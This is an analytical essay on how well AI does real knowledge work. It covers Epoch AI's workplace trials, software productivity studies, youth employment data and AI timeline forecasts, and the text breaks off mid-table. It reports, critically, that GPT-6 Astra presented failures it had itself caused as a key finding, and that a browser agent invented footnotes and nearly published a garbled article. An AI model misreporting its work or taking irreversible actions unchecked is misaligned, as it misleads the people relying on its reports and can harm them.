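Ho thought benchmarks mostly track what is easy to measure. AI had matched professionals on GDPval soon after its release, yet had little visible effect on the economy. He blamed the need to run benchmarks quickly and automatically, which favors tidy tasks with clear answers. That can't be the whole explanation for GDPval, because its official scores come from human graders. The bigger problem is probably that the tasks in such tests are too self-contained, as Brand and Burnham argued. Ho's proposal avoids both problems but gives up some rigor and convenience.

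### Three tasks from a researcher's job

Ho chose three tasks that Epoch AI's staff had already done, mostly from his own work. He picked important tasks that he expected to be difficult for AI, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each. He counted a result as a success only if he would use it himself.

The first task was to rebuild the website for GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation. Visitors to the site can change more than 40 parameters and see graphs of how the economy might develop. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had access to the research paper, the original site and a description of the graphs. It quickly made a working site that might have seemed correct to a visitor who didn't know GATE, but many of the predictions were far from the real model's. In its version, growth in world output started at 5–6%, fell to 3% as automation increased, and rose again near full automation.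 The site also had no way to compare two scenarios.

Next, Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article he had already published, about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. He supplied the survey questions, the forecasts and the outcomes. The first draft had no graphs, left out some of the questions and gave explanations without evidence. Ho made about 40 comments over two rounds. Claude added graphs and links, but the article still had so many small errors that he would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

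The last task was to publish a finished article, which takes Ho about two hours of mostly tedious work. He has to move the text from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and Substack, a newsletter service, and fix the tables, images and footnotes. Claude's browser extension couldn't copy the whole document at once, so it copied one block at a time. After a restart, it began reading the text from screenshots. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser got the main text onto Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have published the garbled article to more than 10,000 subscribers.

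Ho then forecast when AI would succeed at each task on its first try.

| Task | Chance by the end of 2026 | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the GATE website | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish the article on both sites | 10%, very slowly | Mid-2028 |

Ho started his forecast for the website from METR's time horizons. He expected the 50% horizon to double twice in 2026, from about six hours to about a day, and guessed that the website would take a person several days. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that same month, was about 12 hours. One of the two doublings he expected for the year had already happened, which suggests that his date for the website may be too late.

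For publishing, Ho cited METR's finding that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when AI has to operate a screen. A horizon of five hours would shrink to between three and 7.5 minutes. At two doublings a year, it would reach two hours between February and October 2028, which fits Ho's date. Screen work may be improving faster than that. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. The models have to click the right things on the screen, but a game has fixed rules, so this is weak evidence about publishing an article.

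Ho had no trend to extrapolate for the article-writing task. He finds writing an article easier than rebuilding the website, but expects AI to take longer to learn it. Good writing is hard to measure and therefore hard to train for, and AI companies have less to gain from it. By his figures, the United States has about 350,000 writing jobs with median pay of around $70,000, compared with 1.7 million software engineering jobs at $133,000, so total pay in software is roughly nine times as large.

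Even if these forecasts are right, Ho doesn't expect to lose his job in early 2029. He would move on to whatever AI still did badly. If AI became better at preparing questions for Epoch AI's podcast, for example, the hard part would be asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He expects to keep shifting to such tasks for "a handful more years" before AI can do the whole job.

### Eleven tasks and a standard for employees

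In October 2026, Epoch AI published a larger trial. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on tasks that the institute's staff do regularly and judged the results by the standards expected of human work. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model received about as much context as a new employee would, and had its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help, so it didn't get comments on its work as Claude had in Ho's writing task.

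Each task has a rubric, a list of what Epoch AI would expect from an employee's work. A model's score is the percentage of items its work meets, and 100% means that Epoch AI would be happy to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The best models did well on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, but did worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgment. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

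Two of the five areas, research reports and interactive tools, resemble tasks from Ho's trial. No model reliably met the standard, which fits the low odds he gave for 2026. This result only weakly supports his forecasts, because a forecast of 30% would not have been clearly wrong either. It is also little evidence for or against his dates for 2027 to 2029.

Epoch AI has since tested newer models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two models and four others all failed to meet the employee standard. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra only on November 17 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026), and Fable 5.2 had just set the record on the Remote Labor Index. An AI can therefore satisfy a typical client on many freelance projects and still fall short of what a particular employer wants.

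### Partial credit and acceptable work

Hong and colleagues say that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it, so a score of 65% doesn't necessarily mean that AI is about two thirds of the way to doing the job.

If a rubric has 20 items and the work has to meet all of them, a model with a 65% chance of meeting each item, independently of the others, will meet all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. At 95% per item, it will succeed 36% of the time, and at 97%, 54% of the time. The average score could therefore rise by 30 points while most of the work still needed correcting, and the next two points would then make a large difference. Real faults aren't independent, since one misunderstanding can cause several, so these figures only illustrate how far the average score can differ from the share of work that meets every item.

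The items also differ in difficulty, and models may earn most of their points on the easier ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment to test other AI models. It gave them too small a token budget (the limit on how much text a model can produce), so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

A report like this could earn points for clear writing, correct arithmetic and readable graphs, but its conclusion would still be wrong. If the models would have answered 80% of the questions correctly with a high enough length limit, and the failed runs were spread evenly, they would score only about 62%. The failures would probably be more common on hard questions, which tend to need longer answers, so the experiment could also make the models look worse at those questions than they are. Raising the limit and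 rerunning the experiment is easy, but someone first has to notice the problem. A manager who read only the report might plan the full study around a false result.

Fable 5.1 failed in a different way when it had to design a graphic. It had many examples of Epoch AI's style, but it put so much information into the graph that the main point was hard to see. An Epoch AI designer given the same task made a simple chart. Checking the data wouldn't catch this problem, because every number in a cluttered chart can be correct. A large part of the designer's job is deciding what readers need to know and removing the rest.

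On Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that IBTimes UK describes, one serious factual mistake, such as citing a case that doesn't exist, fails the whole assignment on the main measure. This is closer than partial credit to how a law firm would treat the work, but it hides gradual improvement. An AI that went from ten invented citations to one would still score zero. Epoch AI's partial credit can show that kind of progress, while the number of fully acceptable results shows how much work an employer could hand over to AI.

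### Removing the tasks AI can do

Epoch AI removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable one on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. This is stronger evidence than a test score because the employer relies on the result, but making a basic chart is a much smaller task than designing a graphic from scratch.

Removing the chart from the test lowers the average score. If it had stayed as a twelfth task and Fable 5.1 had scored 100% on it, the model's average would have been about 68% instead of 65%. The effect would grow if Epoch AI kept replacing finished tasks with harder ones, and the score could stay at 65% for years while AI took over more of the institute's work. Newman's measure based on open software issues had the same flaw, since it counted only problems AI hadn't yet solved.

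Removing finished tasks makes sense if the aim is to find out what people still have to do. To measure progress, Epoch AI would also need to keep a fixed set of tasks and report how many it has handed over to AI, preferably with the hours each used to take, since making one basic chart may take up very little of anyone's week.

### One small and unusual workplace

Epoch AI's main advantage in judging AI's work is that it knows what good work looks like. It has finished examples, staff who have done the tasks, and a practical reason to care whether the result is usable. A known standard matters more as AI improves, because the remaining faults are harder to describe. The business professor Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI after it turned a tiny keyboard into a game console and planned a business for him. He also found that its weaknesses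 were no longer mainly simple errors. But he had no finished version of either project to compare with the model's work, so he could be impressed more easily than an employer with a fixed standard.

The samples are very small, with 11 tasks and one attempt at each. If a model's score on a single task rose from 50% to 80%, its average would rise by almost three points. If scores across tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average has a standard error of about six points. A difference of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is better, although a score of 65% is clearly far below 100%.

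A more basic problem is that Ho chose the tasks, ran the agents and judged their work himself. He knew AI had done the work, and he was assessing a possible replacement for himself. This could have made him too harsh, or too generous if he was impressed that a machine could do the task at all. Blind grading would help, but people in a small office may still recognize a colleague's writing or charts.

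The standard may also be stricter than the one people meet. Hong and colleagues count work as a failure if it would need revision, but human drafts need revision too. Ho says he usually gets many helpful comments on his own articles. If an employee's first draft met 85% of the rubric, a model that met 90% would already be better at producing first drafts, even though neither draft could be published without revision. Hong and colleagues show that AI can't do the work unaided, but they give no score for human first drafts, so we can't tell how far AI is behind people working under the same conditions.

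Finally, Epoch AI's staff study AI for a living, and their work involves a lot of code, data and writing, so a trial there can't show whether AI could handle insurance claims or a company's accounts. Other researchers would also struggle to repeat it exactly, because the standards depend on one institution's preferences. To address these limits, Ho asked economists, lawyers, mathematicians and others to run their own trials, each with three regular tasks that ideally take up much of their time. Many such trials could cover far more kinds of work, but the most likely volunteers are people who already use AI heavily and know how to get good results from it.

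### A journalist tests a replacement for her boss

*How much of my boss's job can AI do?*, from the technology newsletter Platformer, describes a similar trial with Claude Fable 5. In February 2026, the writer built an agent to do her own job. About six months later, she built another to replace her editor, Casey Newton.

She gave the agent nearly six years of articles, every edit Newton had made to her work and almost a year of staff chats. Its first column, about layoffs at Microsoft, was mediocre. She had Claude compare its work with real Platformer columns and rewrite its own instructions, and its arguments became more concrete. Newton accepted the finished agent's first pitch. The agent then broke down midway through the story, as her earlier one had, but after some help it produced what she considered a pretty good column. It made about one factual error every two columns, which she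 thought was not much worse than a human writer.

The agent was a much weaker editor. She found about 95% of Newton's comments helpful, but only about 30% of the agent's. She still thought the agent's feedback was worth having because it came so quickly. A writer can dismiss a bad comment in seconds, whereas finding the flaw in Astra's experiment could require going back through the runs. So AI can be useful even when it is well below the human standard, if its mistakes are easy to spot and dismiss.

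Platformer's result is even less precise than Epoch AI's, because the percentages are one person's impressions and she knew which comments came from AI. It does suggest that Epoch AI's rule of giving AI one attempt and no help may understate what an employer could get from AI after some setup. The writer had also tried having Claude do another of Newton's duties, which was reminding her to finish her work. The reminders were accurate, but they didn't make her more productive because she didn't care what an AI thought of her.

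## Software development and the employment figures

Epoch AI's trials took place in one small workplace. Software development employs far more people and has better records, because developers log nearly every change they make. AI has also progressed furthest in this field, so if its ability on tasks leads to more output or fewer jobs, the effect should appear there first.

### What "written by AI" leaves out

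Google says that AI writes 75% of its code, and Anthropic puts its own share at more than 80%. Independent estimates for developers in general are lower. In *Who is using AI to code*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognize AI-written code and applied it to the work of 160,097 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing platform. They estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions (small units of a program) in the United States.

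These percentages depend on the total amount of code, which AI itself increases. If a developer writes 100 lines of code a day and an AI model starts adding another 300, AI writes 75% of the code, even though the developer writes as much as before. The extra lines may be useful, or they may be code that nobody would have paid a person to write.

The share of lines written by AI also leaves out most other parts of the job, such as deciding what to build, describing it to the AI and checking the result. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the program. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests by AI agents in popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. People may have read some of these without leaving a comment, so the true share that went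 unreviewed is probably lower.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by accepted pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026, using its records of 196,212 pull requests and of who used AI tools each month.

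Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other things also changed at the company, so AI may not have caused the whole increase. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, then subtracted the change among developers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12%, and accumulated use raised it by roughly another 30%.

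Developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment. Someone who produces a lot of code will also accumulate a lot of AI-written code, which can make AI look more effective than it is. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI gave increases of about 14% and 18%, but neither was clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use, but its size remains uncertain.

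By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. Output per person had roughly doubled, and by the main estimate, AI accounted for less than half of that increase. If people had been doing only a tenth of the work, output per person could have risen about tenfold, so the remaining human work evidently took far more than a tenth of the time.

The target does not seem to have led people to split their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But nobody measured how much the additional code was worth to customers.

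Code review changed more than you would expect from the productivity figure. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterward, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality. However, the share of changes undone would not reveal code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

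This company was an unusually favorable setting for AI, with no limit on what its developers could spend on the tools. By April 2026 they were spending $856 each per month on Claude Code, or about $19 per pull request. With AI, output rose by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the increase could have been due to chance. Many employers depend on old software, so they may gain less.

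### From code to finished software

A pull request is still several steps from a product in use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the effect of AI at each step for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with developers whose AI use went undetected.

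The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that finish a task on their own. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version of the program ready for users.

| Stage | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
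| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

If these developers typed as many lines as before and AI wrote the rest, AI would have written 94% of their code, but they would release only 30% more software.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of bottlenecks. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and their results imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. An elasticity near zero means that more of one input can hardly make up for a lack of the other. If both inputs have equal weight, which is a simplification, a single stage looks like this:

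Y = (½X^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

Here X is the amount of code that reaches the stage, H is human effort, and Y is the stage's output. All three start at 1. With human effort unchanged, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%. Even unlimited code would not raise output by more than 26%, because people could not review and release it any faster.

In this model, AI can write almost all the code long before it replaces developers. The limit disappears once AI can also do the human part of every stage. Output could then rise sharply after years of modest gains, so a small effect on releases today is weak evidence about how far off that point is. The AI reviews at He and colleagues' company may be an early step toward that point, if they are good enough to replace human reviews.

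Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose after mid-2025, sharply in some stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or customers may need more time to find them. The figures also exclude software that companies build for their own use, which could have improved.

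### METR's randomized trial

In the best-known experiment on AI and programming, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Between February and June 2025, the developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

That result applies to tools from early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported the results the following February (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

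METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. For example, if AI halves the time for four of a developer's ten one-hour tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it cuts her total time by 20%, but METR will measure no saving if she keeps those four tasks out of the trial.

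Lower pay may also have discouraged people, since METR had cut it from $150 an hour to $50. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not say how long a task had taken. As AI improves, professionals who will work without it become harder to find, which is a problem for any measure of progress that needs a group without AI.

### Better models and faster professionals

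For other professions, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) directly links a model's capability to the productivity of people who use it. In the experiment, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own fields, such as revising a report or evaluating a supplier contract. Merali randomly assigned each person one of 13 AI models or none. Experts graded the work on a seven-point scale, and participants who earned good grades received double pay.

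Access to any model raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91 and made people much faster. The differences between models were modest, with each year of model progress cutting the time for a task by about 8%. At that rate, a task that takes an hour with this year's model would still take about 40 minutes with one released five years later. METR's time horizons grew more than threefold a year over the same period, so models can improve greatly on that measure while speeding up office work only a little.

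The quality of people's finished work did not improve with newer models, although the models' unaided work did. Merali concludes that people settle for a certain standard. A study of people working with AI might therefore not detect the threshold at which a model's own work becomes better than what a person produces with its help.

The participants used ordinary chatbots with few tools, and the average task took only 26 minutes. On tasks that involved several steps in other software, the gain in earnings was small and could have been due to chance. Agents might do much better on these tasks. Merali estimates that continued progress could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade, or 1.8% a year. That would be a large effect on the economy, but it is far from AI doing the work alone.

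### Young workers in exposed occupations

If AI were taking over knowledge work, employers would presumably need fewer people to do it. The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study first released in 2025. It uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in the United States.

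The study divides occupations into five groups by "exposure", based on GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible each occupation's O*NET tasks are to automation by language models. The most exposed group includes software developers, and the least exposed includes cleaners and manual laborers. Exposure estimates what AI could affect, but doesn't measure whether employers use AI or whether AI does the work well.

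Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), which is the gap Brynjolfsson and colleagues report. About half of that gap is missed growth, and the rest is an actual decline in employment.

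The gap was 15% a year earlier on the same measure. It opened because employers hired fewer young people, while young people left their jobs at a lower rate than before. Base pay barely changed. Employment among workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups rose by about 10%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole gap, that would be about 1% of the jobs in the sample.

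The age pattern is consistent with AI being able to do much of a beginner's work but not an experienced colleague's. Newcomers tend to rely on knowledge from courses and textbooks, which AI models also have, while experienced workers know their employer's customers and systems. The declines were also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to automate tasks.

### Rival explanations

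Several other changes could have hurt the same young workers. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work made it harder to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in each respect. The table shows how far employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell relative to employment of the same age group in the least exposed fifth. The table's main sample covers only employers with records since 2018.

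| Adjustment for | Shortfall | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points | Yes |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points | Yes |
| Remote work | 15.2 points | Yes |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 points | Borderline |
| All three | 8.0 points | No |

Excluding technology firms and computer occupations hardly changes the result either. Education is the serious challenge, because the gap halves when the comparison is between occupations with similar shares of graduates. There are two possible explanations, and the data can't distinguish between them. Young graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. AI may also harm graduates because it is good at what colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

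The timing also casts doubt on AI as the cause. Exposed occupations gained 13 points on the others early in the pandemic, then started losing ground in mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. By late 2022 they were back where they had been in 2018 and 2019, relative to the others. A simple return to normal would have ended there, but they kept losing ground for more than three years. Something new must have caused this further loss, though it was not necessarily AI.

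ADP's customers are also not representative of the whole economy. In a large national survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was only 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The two sources gave very similar results for professional, information and financial services, where much knowledge work takes place, and differed mostly on education, health and public administration. Some of the jobs missing from large, established firms may also have moved to new firms that the sample leaves out.

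### Young workers in other data

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant increase in unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026, despite fears of a sudden rise. They compared unemployment from June to August with earlier summers, and with the rates for older graduates and for young people without degrees. The result held even when they included people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. They found some link between higher unemployment in 2026 and occupations that allow remote work.

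This contradicts the Stanford study less than it seems to. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a café instead lowers employment of young people in an exposed occupation, but she doesn't raise the unemployment rate because she still has a job.

European studies also disagree. In November, Germany's ifo Institute reported that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14% since 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Total employment rose by 1.8% in those occupations and fell by 6.4% in the least exposed ones. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) compares this with an analysis by the EU agency Eurofound, which found no disproportionate effect on young people. Across the EU, the share of workers aged 15 to 29 who were new hires fell from 17.9% in 2022 to 15.9% in 2025, a decline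 of 11%. Among workers aged 30 to 49, it fell from 10.2% to 8.9%, a decline of 13%.

Bertheau (2026) reports in *L'IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes* that since late 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 in France have fallen by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed. But *Generative AI*, a summary of the same research by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that total employment has changed about as much at firms that use AI intensively as at other firms.

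In Canada, by contrast, the hiring rate for young people fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI (from 4% to 3.3%) than in jobs that AI could more easily replace (from 3.2% to 3%), according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. In coding-intensive jobs it fell from 2.5% to 1.9%. That rate had risen above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so employers may simply have been correcting for hiring too many people then.

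Young people have had more trouble finding work in many countries, including in jobs with little exposure to AI. There is fairly good evidence that AI has made this worse in exposed occupations in the United States, Germany and France, but it is unclear by how much. A smaller generation or more time spent in education could also explain part of the decline in youth employment in Germany.

### Adoption and layoffs

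Most American firms still don't report using AI. The share that told the US Census Bureau they used it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to an August 2026 article by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Freedom Bunker's *ADP Private Payrolls Miss As October Gets Revised Down* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs put the share of establishments at 25.0% by early December. Surveys of workers have given figures close to 50%. They can differ this much because large firms employ more people and workers may use AI without their employer's involvement.

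A business counts as a user whether AI does half its accounting or one employee uses it to write emails. Adoption can therefore reach 100% while AI does little of the work.

Goldman's economists now find significantly weaker job growth in industries that use more AI, and they list marketing, graphic design and customer service among the areas affected. ADP's figures for 2026 partly fit this finding. Professional and business services lost 108,000 jobs by November, while private employment as a whole grew by 769,000. But health and education accounted for 520,000 of the new jobs, and their growth has little to do with whether AI can do office work.

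The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which helped build the Remote Labor Index, has proposed tracking lost wages. CAIS's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) describes a website that combines the number of job cuts companies attribute to AI with those workers' average salaries, then estimates the loss per person in each state. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counted more than 100,000 such cuts in the first half of 2026. If each of those workers had earned $90,000 a year and none found another job, together they would lose more than $9 billion in a year.

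The dashboard is easy to understand, and it puts a price on harm, which benchmark scores don't do. But it has serious weaknesses as a measure of AI's ability. It ignores the jobs that AI creates and the people who find new work, as CAIS acknowledges. It also relies on companies' explanations for their layoffs. A company that hired too many people may blame AI, and one that fears bad publicity may avoid mentioning it. Above all, the dashboard counts only layoffs, so it would show no loss if employers stopped hiring beginners but dismissed no one. The Stanford study found that employers are adjusting by hiring less.

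Surveys of workers also miss the jobs that employers decided not to advertise, because nobody can report losing such a job. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% said they had received a promotion related to AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026).

### Why employment and ability can diverge

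Employment can stay high after AI becomes good enough to replace people. Before cutting jobs, firms have to adopt the technology, connect it to their systems and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Employment contracts and notice periods also delay cuts, and many firms would rather wait for people to leave than dismiss them.

The number of developers a company needs also depends on demand for software. If AI multiplies a developer's output by 1.46, a company needs 32% fewer developers to produce the same amount of software. But if software becomes cheaper and customers want 46% more of it, the company needs as many developers as before. At He and colleagues' company, total pull requests rose 3.1 times while output per active developer rose 2.09 times, so the number of people submitting code must have grown by almost half. Some of them may have been managers who had previously written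 little code, but there is no sign that higher productivity reduced the number of developers.

Wages are just as hard to interpret. Pay may rise even as employment falls if AI takes over the simple tasks in an occupation, because the remaining work requires more expertise, but it may fall if AI takes over the expert tasks and more people can do what is left. The flat pay in the Stanford data could mean that these effects cancel out or that employers are slow to change salaries. The data also exclude bonuses and shares, which are an important part of pay in many exposed occupations.

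Employment can also fall before AI can do the work. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, updated monthly, suggests that groups such as young workers in occupations exposed to AI can give early warning of changes in the wider labor market. But a firm that expects AI to do junior work in two years may stop hiring beginners now, since training them takes time and money. If the firm is wrong, it will have to start hiring again, and the earlier decline will have reflected only its expectations of AI.

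## The AI Futures Project's forecasts and the argument for expecting it soon

The most detailed argument that AI will soon outperform people at knowledge work comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which AI companies automate programming, then AI research, and soon afterward have systems that outperform people at nearly everything. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later.

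The AI Futures Project argues that AI will first learn to do the work of an AI company's programmers, then that of its researchers. It expects research to then go much faster and the improved systems to master the rest of office work, so its argument doesn't depend on how quickly AI is improving at accounting or law today. The group's forecasts use a milestone for each stage.

| Milestone | Definition |
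|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The last milestone is stricter than doing most knowledge work better than the people who now do it, so AI should outperform those people before it reaches that milestone. The definitions are hard to apply. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no company will ever face the choice described in the first definition, so two people could disagree about whether AI had met it and have no way to settle the disagreement. One of the forecasters accepted the criticism but said the alternatives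 they had considered all seemed worse.

### From a time horizon to a date

The AI Futures Project originally forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. The forecasters chose a horizon that would correspond to the milestone and estimated how quickly horizons were doubling. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, shortened both the required horizon and the doubling time. Kokotajlo cut his required 80% horizon from three years of work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and his colleague Eli Lifland lowered his to 4.5.

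A simple version of the calculation starts from the 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes that METR published for Mythos Preview in May 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 645 times as long, so reaching it takes 9.3 doublings. The table gives the resulting dates for three required horizons if the horizon doubles every four months or every seven months. The seven-month rate is close to METR's trend for 2019 to early 2025.

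| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | Date at 4 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| 3 working years | 10.9 | End of 2029 | September 2032 |
| 125 working years | 16.3 | October 2031 | November 2035 |

The 125 years is Lifland's median estimate of the requirement. Compared with Kokotajlo, he thinks that an Automated Coder would need to be more reliable and that the relevant projects are longer, partly because the two count the time of many people working in parallel differently. METR's tasks take 30 hours at most, so nobody can test either estimate yet.

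In April, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's date is about a year earlier than the simple calculation gives, because the group's full model allows each doubling to take less time than the one before. In Lifland's comparison of their assumptions, raising the required time horizon in Kokotajlo's version from one year to 125 years moved the date from October 2028 to December 2029. The seven extra doublings took 14 months, but would have taken 31 if each had taken the initial 4.5 months.

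### Coding speed-up and revenue

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" for this purpose. It is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people strongly disagree about how much the trend will accelerate. The update added two alternative measures, which are how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and how much revenue the companies earn.

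If AI makes programmers u times as fast, the gain is u − 1, and the speed-up method assumes that this gain doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

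METR's second trial of AI programming tools found gains equivalent to speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these figures understated the real gains. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to May 2029, and starting from 1.04 would move it to spring 2030. Slower growth matters about as much. If the gain doubled every ten months from a starting speed-up of 2, the date would be early 2030.

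The doubling time is also hard to establish, since much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's surveys of its own staff. The speed-up that staff reported rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Lifland and colleagues expect employees to exaggerate, but point out that a constant exaggeration would still leave a fast trend. The exaggeration may not be constant, however, because enthusiasm for a tool can grow faster than its usefulness. METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey in a risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and how hard it is for people to judge such effects.

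Revenue is at least easier to measure. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Revenue can also keep rising while AI only assists people, so it is a poor guide to when a company could do without its engineers.

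All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues took as a somewhat encouraging sign. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because each method extends a recent trend to an end point the forecasters had to guess, and the same burst of progress in programming raised all three trends.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
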